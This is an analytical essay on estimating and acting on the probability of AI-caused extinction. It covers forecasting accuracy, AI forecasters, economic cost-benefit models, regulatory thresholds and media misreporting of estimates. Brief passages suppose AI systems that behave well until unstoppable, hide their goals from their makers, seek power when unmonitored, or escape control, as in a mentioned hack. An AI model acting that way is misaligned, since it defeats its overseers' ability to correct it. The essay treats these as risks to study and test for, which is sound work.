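Selection can also bias estimates downward, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to enter the field and so be missing from surveys of AI researchers. People who earn their living from AI also have a motive to believe it is safe. Forecasting sites can't penalize anyone for underestimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are reasons to expect underestimates, but they find them less persuasive than the reasons to expect overestimates, and they set them aside because of their view about the burden of proof.

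Humanity's survival so far is also subject to a selection effect, because anyone who looks back will find that their species hasn't gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low. This matters for Alexander, who, like most people, starts from the observation that the world has gone a very long time without being destroyed. The record of lesser disasters is more useful, since people would have survived to write about a new technology that killed half of humanity, and there is no such case.

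Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity and can never recover, so they think it is rational for an unsure forecaster to report the top of her range. This effect is real but isn't obviously a bias. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. She should then put the chance of the event at the average, 2.8%, which is well above the median. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the score rewards reporting the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief".

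Estimates can also agree because forecasters copy one another. The 2022 tournament paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers had tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, and it did as well as ordinary scoring. The case for the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI. The tournament's medians are now public, so anyone who wanted the bonus in a second tournament could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust it slightly. The estimates might then converge even if nobody had learned more about the risk.

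Non-experts can hardly avoid deferring to someone, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that expert consensus is usually trustworthy, but on this question the experts' guesses run from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Alexander thinks an expert's number should lead people to the expert's reasons, so if Yoshua Bengio says 20%, that is a good reason to read Bengio.

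People who combine experts' numbers should also check for double counting. Hinton's usual 10–20% already takes his colleagues' views into account, so averaging it with their estimates counts those views twice. His higher personal estimate would be the right one to include.

### What forecasters got right and wrong about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do think people can usefully forecast AI's progress, because such forecasts can be checked within a few years. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred.

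| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. These aren't independent tests, because AI systems improved at everything at once, so anyone who underestimated the overall pace was bound to miss all four. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. It is closer to that of one test, or about 2 or 4 to 1.

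Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', since past research had found that trained forecasters beat experts in the field. These results don't support that. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Neither group consistently underestimated technological progress, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

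The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term estimates to believe, as the institute had hoped it would.

Still, the record helps to correct one part of an estimate. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their 0.38% chance of extinction when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. They were wrong about the speed of AI, and if they were also wrong to doubt that human-level AI would arrive by then, correcting that alone would raise their estimate to somewhat more than 1.5%, about half of the experts' 3%. The rest of the difference comes from what each group thinks advanced AI would do, and there is no record yet to check those views against.

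People who worry about AI have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. The group was also about right on most of the other benchmarks.

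The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world than on its test scores. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Forecasting a catastrophe is much more like forecasting these effects than like forecasting a test score.

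Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast for the year, of how long a software task AI could complete half the time, already looked too low by early March. In the summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, and AI solved one in September.

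Experts whom Alexander consulted disagreed about why this keeps happening. Some think forecasters may have made one large mistake that looks like many, because AI's abilities all rise together, and expect them to do better in future. Others think the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as that models keep getting better as they get larger. If the second group is right, the sceptics' preference for frequencies would be a disadvantage here, even though it helps forecasters win tournaments on other subjects.

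### How good AI forecasters have become

AIRO's estimates are only as reliable as the AI models that produce them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that comparisons with its 2024 data become less reliable over time.

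Good Judgment also asks how much of the AI systems' skill is copying. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore takes less independent judgement than it seems to, but the result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems.

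Metaculus gives professional forecasters and bots the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Neither team can therefore win by drawing easier questions, which made the difference in the case of F and G. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots finished 20 points per question behind ten professionals. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a gap of only 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck.

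An AI also won Metaculus's open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

All these tests involve questions that are settled within months. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but a forecast about 2100 looks decades ahead.

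An AI forecaster's great strength is research. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, notes that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This helps least when there are no such frequencies. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress, and researchers at the institute told Alexander that this has no easy fix. If you ask a model to pretend that it expects very fast progress, it raises all its estimates for AI without working out the consequences.

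Agreement between AI forecasters is also only weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that colds would become half as common by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The match suggests that the AI systems reason much as a skilled person would. But checking whether 7% was a good forecast would require the outcomes of many such questions, so nobody will know for years, if ever.

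### Learning from smaller disasters

Several sets of forecasts could test Harford's idea that smaller disasters are informative about larger ones. AIRO's forecasts start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People will also be able to check the LEAP experts' 62% estimate for a major harm event by 2050, and the estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected for catastrophes by 2030.

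If these forecasts prove badly wrong, the same forecasters' estimates of extinction will deserve less trust. If they prove right, the next step would be to extrapolate the pattern to larger accidents, as astronomers do with asteroids. This is hard because small differences in the data can greatly change the result. Suppose AI accidents kill at least 100 people ten times in a decade, and one of the ten kills at least 1,000. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, the chance of one that kills a billion people is about one in a million per decade. If three of the ten had killed at least 1,000, a difference that could easily be luck, the same method would give about 0.2%, roughly two thousand times as high.

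Asteroids also obey the same physics at every size, while an AI takeover may not be a bigger version of an AI accident. An AI like Alexander's cake-baker, which behaves well until nobody can stop it, wouldn't cause a series of small takeovers first, so a long run without accidents would be only partly reassuring. And a run of serious accidents might lead governments to act, which would make the larger disaster less likely than extrapolating from those accidents would suggest.

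The nearest thing to a small impact may be a case where an AI escapes human control and does limited harm. Someone who expects a takeover would probably count the Hugging Face hack as one. LeCun wouldn't, because he blames the engineers who built the test environment. People can't count the small cases until they agree on what larger event these are small versions of, and their disagreement about that is much the same one that made their estimates differ.

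## Using an estimate to make a decision

Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that this bewildered experts. Whether 15% is a lot depends partly on what people can do about it. A government deciding whether to act needs to know how much the action would change the probability and how much it would cost. Spending money to reduce a 50% risk makes no sense if nobody can reduce it, but a cheap rule may be worth adopting if it would halve a 0.5% risk.

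### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A unit could be a trillion dollars or anything else that puts all the costs on one scale. The government has three options:

- Doing nothing costs 0.
- Moderate safeguards cost 1 and cut the risk by 30%.
- A halt to the most advanced AI costs 20 and cuts the risk by 80%.

The expected cost of an option is its price plus 1,000 times the risk that remains. If the risk is 5% and safeguards reduce it to 3.5%, the expected cost of safeguards is 1 + (1,000 × 3.5%) = 36.

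| Risk if the government does nothing new | Nothing | Safeguards | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.7 | 20.2 | Nothing |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 22 | Safeguards |
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 30 | Halt |
| 10% | 100 | 71 | 40 | Halt |
| 50% | 500 | 351 | 120 | Halt |

The choice changes at the break-even probability, where two options are equally good:

break-even probability = extra cost ÷ (cost of catastrophe × extra share of the risk removed)

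Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Safeguards cost 1 unit more than doing nothing and remove 30% of the risk, so they are the better choice if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ 300, or 0.33%. A halt costs 19 units more than safeguards and removes another 50% of the original risk, so it is better than safeguards if the probability is above 19 ÷ 500, or 3.8%.

Two people who put the risk at 5% and 50% should therefore make the same choice, while two who put it at 1% and 10% should make different ones, although the estimates in both pairs differ by a factor of ten. The first pair would still disagree about how much to give up for a halt, which is worth up to 26 units at 5% and up to 251 at 50%.

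The probability in the table assumes that the government does nothing new, so an estimate that already allows for a halt needs converting first. For example, 3% with a halt corresponds to 15% without one. A reader of Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasts assume strict regulation.

The break-even points also depend on guesses about costs and effects.

| What changes | Safeguards beat nothing above | A halt beats safeguards above |
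|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original figures) | 0.33% | 3.8% |
| Safeguards cut the risk by 60% | 0.17% | 9.5% |
| A halt cuts the risk by only 50% | 0.33% | 9.5% |
| A halt costs 100 | 0.33% | 19.8% |
| A catastrophe costs 10,000 | 0.033% | 0.38% |
| A halt *raises* the risk by 10% | 0.33% | Never |

The last row matters because Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. This could happen if careful developers obeyed a halt and careless ones carried on in secret. In that case, even someone who puts the risk at 90% should oppose the halt. People who are unsure whether a halt would lower or raise the risk can average the possibilities. If there is a 60% chance that a halt cuts the risk by 80% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 20%, the average effect is a 40% cut, and the break-even point rises to 19%. Two people who both put the risk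 at 10% can therefore reasonably disagree about a halt if they expect it to have different effects.

### Deciding with a range

Many people don't have a single probability estimate. An imprecise probability represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 3%. The expected loss from each option is then also a range, and these ranges may overlap.

One way to choose is minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how much more it costs than the best option at that probability. In this example, each option's largest regret is at one end of the range, so only the ends need checking.

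| Option | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if it is 3% | Regret if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 380 |
| Safeguards | 0.7 | 0 | 231 |
| Halt | 19.2 | 4 | 0 |

If the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 3%, the largest regret is 8 for doing nothing, 0.7 for safeguards and 19.2 for a halt, so safeguards have the smallest. If the range is 0.1% to 50%, the largest regret is 380 for doing nothing, 231 for safeguards and 19.2 for a halt, so a halt has the smallest.

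The rule is not entirely neutral, because in a choice between two options it always gives the same answer as the single probability halfway between the ends of the range. A government that says only "0.1% to 50%" is therefore acting as if the risk were about 25%. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, is 2.2%, and at that risk safeguards are better than a halt. Anyone who can persuade the government to raise the top of its range can also change the decision, without offering any evidence that the high figure is likely.

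Some philosophers think it is irrational to use a range at all. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. The argument is about a series of choices, and it can be adapted to AI. Suppose a country has an old safety rule that costs 3 units and could adopt a new one that costs 1. Each removes 30% of the original risk. The old rule is worth keeping if the risk is above 1%, and the new one is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.33%. A government whose range is 0.1% to 3% might keep the old rule because the risk could be 3%, and refuse the new one because it could be 0.1%. It would then pay 3 units for protection it could have had for 1. No single probability would justify both decisions, because it would have to be both above 1% and below 0.33%.

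In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. For example, a government that considered both rules together would see that swapping them saves 2 units whatever the risk is. This seems right for one careful person, but in a real government different ministers may decide in different years, and each could make a defensible choice that is wasteful in combination with the other. Under minimax regret, the government would avoid this particular waste by keeping the old rule and adopting the new one, because the midpoint of the range is 1.55%.

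### What economists have calculated

Economists have replaced the invented units with money. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their own risk of dying. In Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the question is whether the US should spend $400 billion over a decade on reducing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Their calculation has five steps:

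1. The spending cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, a deliberately low value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
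5. Since the benefit may come only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The spending therefore passes the test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. It would break even with a cut of 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley did not base the 0.1-point cut on a measurement. They defend it as a low bar and think 0.5 is more likely. Most of the money would go on pandemics. They expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion, which by the same arithmetic would break even if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000.

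The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of economic output per person. The US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. His central case assumes that AI brings a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP on this every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions in ten million simulations, the average is 8.1%. In a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

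These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the central case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If the cost covers all ten years, the optimal amount in the central case is zero, spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is optimal at a risk of 10%. Jones's general conclusion may still be right, because his assumption about what money can achieve is very pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar reduces risk more than twenty times as much. That difference affects the result more than whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

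Economists have also asked whether to build the technology at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The AI is worth running as long as that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Here that ratio is 10, so the AI passes the test. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the AI would not be worth running. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

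If running an AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long people should run it depends on their risk aversion, which is higher the less they gain from extra wealth. People value their lives more as they get richer, and this happens faster when they are more risk-averse. With a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises, and they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance.

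Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanently faster growth. Growiec and Prettner ask the same question, but assume growth of 30% a year instead of 10%.

| Risk aversion | Jones | Jones, if AI also halves the yearly death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

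Longer lives make so much difference because they add years of life, which is also what a catastrophe would take away. People who are already rich would gain little from more money but a lot from another hundred years of life.

With their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people should build transformative AI only if the chance of doom is below 0.28%. That limit depends on a doubtful assumption about how much people consume relative to the minimum they need to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Survival would then cost about a dollar a year, and a year of life would be worth around 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six. If survival costs $1,000 a year, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%.

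They also estimate that, at a risk aversion of 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a one-off 10% risk of extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, living on an eighth of your income means living as you would have seven years earlier. The estimate also assumes a solution that removes the risk entirely, and no such solution is available.

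All these models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones admits that many people instinctively disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* thinks Jones's model "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" because it leaves out the main arguments against extinction.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

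Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that he exists, because an eternity in hell would be infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in arguments about AI. If the harm of extinction includes the loss of everyone who might have lived, it is so great that even a tiny probability makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

The worked example shows when this objection applies. Thorstad once put the probability of doom at one in five million. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.0002 units, and safeguards that cost 1 unit are a waste of money. If someone multiplies the loss by a million to count future generations, the expected loss becomes 200 units, and a halt is the best option almost regardless of the evidence, because the stake is so large.

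At 5%, however, a halt is the better choice with the original 1,000 units. Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies economically large measures, so nobody needs to believe in a 90% risk to want to act. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Few people would call wearing a seat belt a Pascal's wager, even though it protects against the smaller risk.

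Shulman and Thornley accept part of the objection. They think a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by paying researchers not to do research or keeping colonies underground to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley base their case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

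A decision can also resemble Pascal's wager when one person's effect on the risk is tiny. The risk may be 10%, but one person's donation might change it by one part in a trillion, and with an effect that small it is hard to know whether the donation helps or harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about reliability are a much better objection to estimates of several percent than the comparison with Pascal is.

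### Acceptable risk in other industries

Regulators in other industries often set a limit instead of working out a break-even point. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further action. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Aviation regulators require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

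A 10% risk of extinction per decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit for the public. Shulman and Thornley's 1% per decade, for all three dangers together, is ten times the limit. The comparison is fair to the person at risk, who would die in either case. But it ignores the benefits of AI, and regulators chose those limits for risks that engineers can calculate from the failure rates of parts.

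Proposals for AI try to get around the lack of a reliable calculation. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. In 2024 the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but rely mainly on capability thresholds. These are based on abilities that people can test for, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company whose model crosses a threshold has to add protections, even if nobody knows whether the risk has gone from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%.

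### Who has to justify what

A limit also settles who has to provide the evidence. An aircraft maker, for example, must show that its plane is safe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on governments that want to impose restrictions, because they are thinking about the state's use of force. They don't mind companies or private individuals relying on forecasts. But a government that banned the open release of AI models would be asking the people who benefit from them to give them up because of a speculative danger. They think it would owe those people an explanation they could accept, and that a forecast of, say, 10% wouldn't be enough.

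The reply is that allowing development also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Carissa Véliz, who doubts the high estimates, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared this to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Governments already restrict people who endanger others, for example by banning drunk driving even when nobody is hit.

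Companies also can't easily solve the problem on their own. Jones tells Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose a halt by one company costs 5 units and cuts the total risk by only 1%, because its rivals carry on. The break-even risk is then 50%, even if the company cares about everyone in the world. The break-even risk for the joint halt, compared with doing nothing, is 2.5%. A company can therefore sincerely say that the risk is 10%, that it would welcome a law to stop every company, and that it won't stop alone.

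Narayanan and Kapoor's test is that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. Safeguards would pass it if they had other benefits worth at least 1 unit, such as fewer cyberattacks. They would then beat doing nothing at every probability, and people who disagree about extinction could all support them. But if the risk is really 50%, a government that stops at safeguards does 231 units worse than one that halts. The test therefore isn't neutral between the two sides, because it protects people from making sacrifices for a danger that may not exist but leaves them exposed if the danger is large.

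The drunk driver comparison also has a weakness, because everyone agrees that drunk drivers are dangerous, while people disagree about AI. Demanding a justification seems reasonable, but anyone who demands one only for restrictions is assuming that the risk is low.

### Which information is worth buying

A government that can't agree on an estimate may be able to pay for better evidence. Conditional forecasts help show which evidence would matter.

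Suppose the government puts the risk at 3% and would therefore choose safeguards, at an expected cost of 22 units. A research programme could test whether advanced AI systems hide their goals from their makers. The government thinks there is a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise its estimate to 11%, and an 80% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 1%. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 3%, as they must if the government's beliefs are consistent. After an alarming result it would choose the halt, at an expected cost of 42 units, and after a reassuring one it would keep the safeguards, at 8. The expected cost with the test is (20% × 42) + (80% × 8) = 14.8 units, which is 7.2 less than without it, so the test is worth up to 7.2 units.

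Now suppose the government starts at 20%, and a different test would move its estimate to either 10% or 30%. This test would change the estimate by more percentage points, but the government would choose a halt in both cases, so the test would not help it decide. Information has practical value only if it could move an estimate across a break-even point before the government has to choose.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. For some of these questions, and for a popular one from a forecasting site, the table shows how much of the superforecasters' uncertainty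 about extinction the answer would remove on average.

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems seriously disempower people in some country by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Will revenue from deep learning pass a set level by 2030? | 1.7% |
| Will a computer pass a particular version of the Turing test? | 0.3% |

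The 2030 question about disempowerment counts events such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions on the forecasting sites. The study was small, and the forecasters spent at most a minute on each question, but the results suggest that a website's most popular questions are a poor guide to what governments should monitor.

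An event can also be informative about risk without causing it. High revenue from AI may be a sign that progress is fast, but taxing the revenue away wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. Learning the most informative answer in the table would involve a great many deaths, so the best information to seek is the kind that tests can reveal earlier, such as whether models seek power when there is no sign that they are being monitored.

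### Should a 10% risk stop someone saving for a pension?

After the warnings of September 2026, The Irish Times asked why anyone should invest in a pension if there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030. The deadline was wrong, but the question is a good one. It differs from the government's question because saving doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, only how well a person lives if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

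If a 35-year-old woman's savings grow by 4% a year after inflation, every £100 she saves now will be worth £324 when she retires at 65. The table shows this amount multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens before then, assuming that the risk stays constant and that a catastrophe would make her savings worthless.

| Risk per decade | Chance of no catastrophe in 30 years | Expected value of £100 saved |
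|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | £315 |
| 10% | 73% | £236 |
| 30% | 34% | £111 |
| 50% | 12.5% | £41 |

At 10% per decade, saving is still worthwhile. The risk has the same effect as cutting her return from 4% a year to about 2.9%. The expected value falls below the original £100 only when the risk exceeds about 32% per decade. Tax relief or an employer's contribution would raise that limit.

She might reasonably save somewhat less. Suppose she expects 30 years of work and 20 of retirement, values every year equally, and has a risk aversion of 1. Without the risk, she should set aside 40% of her lifetime wealth for retirement. With a 10% risk per decade, that falls to about 34%, because she is less likely to need the money, and with a 50% risk per decade it falls to about 10%.

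These averages understate the case for saving, because spending the money could leave her poor for twenty years if the world carries on, while saving it would only mean she had missed some holidays if the world ends. The risk may also be concentrated in the next decade, in which case her chance of reaching retirement without a catastrophe could be close to 90% rather than 73%. A bigger uncertainty is what happens to money if AI goes well. Very fast growth might make her pension unnecessary, or it might eliminate her wages and leave her savings as her main income.

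A high estimate may change other parts of her life before it changes her pension. Gowers writes that he put off thinking about extinction partly because he was afraid of what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. A 30% chance over five years is about 51% over a decade if the rate stays the same, and at that level the pension would be a poor investment too.

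## Reporting an estimate to the public

The Irish Times asked about pensions because it had the wrong deadline for Hubinger's estimate. Several outlets made the same mistake in September 2026. It was an easy mistake to make because Coxon and Hubinger had posted on X about the same danger less than 90 minutes apart, and both mentioned a "decade".

### What happened to Hubinger's 10%

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. In the reply that Axios quotes, Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He shared the belief that it could happen with colleagues, but gave the number only as his own estimate. It covers the ten years to September 2036.

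A reader who combines Hubinger's and Coxon's posts gets a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man wrote. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a newsletter article that attacks such figures, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030. The Canadian newspaper L'Express gave the ten-year period correctly but credited the estimate to Coxon.

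| Version | Whose estimate | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | more than 10% | within the next decade |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | more than 10% | this decade |
| The Irish Times | an unnamed "whistleblower" at Anthropic | more than 10% | 2030 |
| Shendruk | Hubinger | more than 10% | 2030 |
| L'Express | Coxon | 10% | within ten years |
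| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 |
| Scribner | "AI researchers" | "non-zero" | the next decade |

The new deadline is the most misleading change. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 3.4% by the end of 2029, so the change makes the danger look about three times as great. Changing the speaker also misleads, because the Los Angeles Times' summary made one man's opinion look like an estimate shared by several researchers. Scribner's "non-zero" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate for a chance of one in a million.

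Of the four parts of a fully stated estimate, only the outcome appeared in every report, perhaps because "kill all humans" is short and hard to misread. Outlets often left out the condition, though GDN Online reported that Hubinger was more worried about AI that improves itself than about present models, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) explained that Coxon had resigned over the same prospect. Without that condition, a reader might think the danger comes from the chatbot on her phone. No outlet reported an assumed response because Hubinger hadn't given one.

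If someone gives an estimate without a deadline, somebody else may supply one. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026), a psychologist who is sceptical of AI doom, notes that Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Pinker then brings in the year 2027, by then about six weeks away, from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. But 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. A hurried reader could conclude that Alexander sees a one-in-three chance of extinction within weeks.

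Comparisons between estimates can mislead when the estimates cover different outcomes and dates. The Irish Times compared the nine expert forecasters' 30.5% estimate that most of humanity would die by 2200 with the 2022 tournament's 2.1% estimate that at least a tenth would die by 2100. It also attributed the tournament's low figures to superforecasters and "other experts", but they came only from the superforecasters, while the tournament's AI experts gave much higher ones.

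### The same number in different ears

Lina Khan offered her 15% estimate of the chance of doom as a reason to call her an optimist, though it is only slightly less than the risk in one round of Russian roulette (one in six, or about 17%). If optimism is the belief that a good outcome is likely, she is right, since she puts the chance of avoiding doom at 85%. Her figure is also low compared with those of Hendrycks or Yudkowsky. Most people don't know those figures, so even when they understand the number, they compare it with dangers they do know, such as flying, and find it appalling.

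The Irish Times ended its article by telling readers not to be downbeat, because the odds on humans still existing by 2030 were "almost 90 per cent". This is the same estimate, with the same wrong deadline, restated as a chance of survival. It sounds reassuring in that form, even though few people would board a plane with the same chance of landing safely.

People also react to how familiar a danger is. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, quotes James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why they think of airlines as more dangerous than cars. This may explain some of the alarm about AI, but it can't show that the alarm is excessive. We know that people overrate the danger of flying only because airlines have a long safety record, and AI has no such record.

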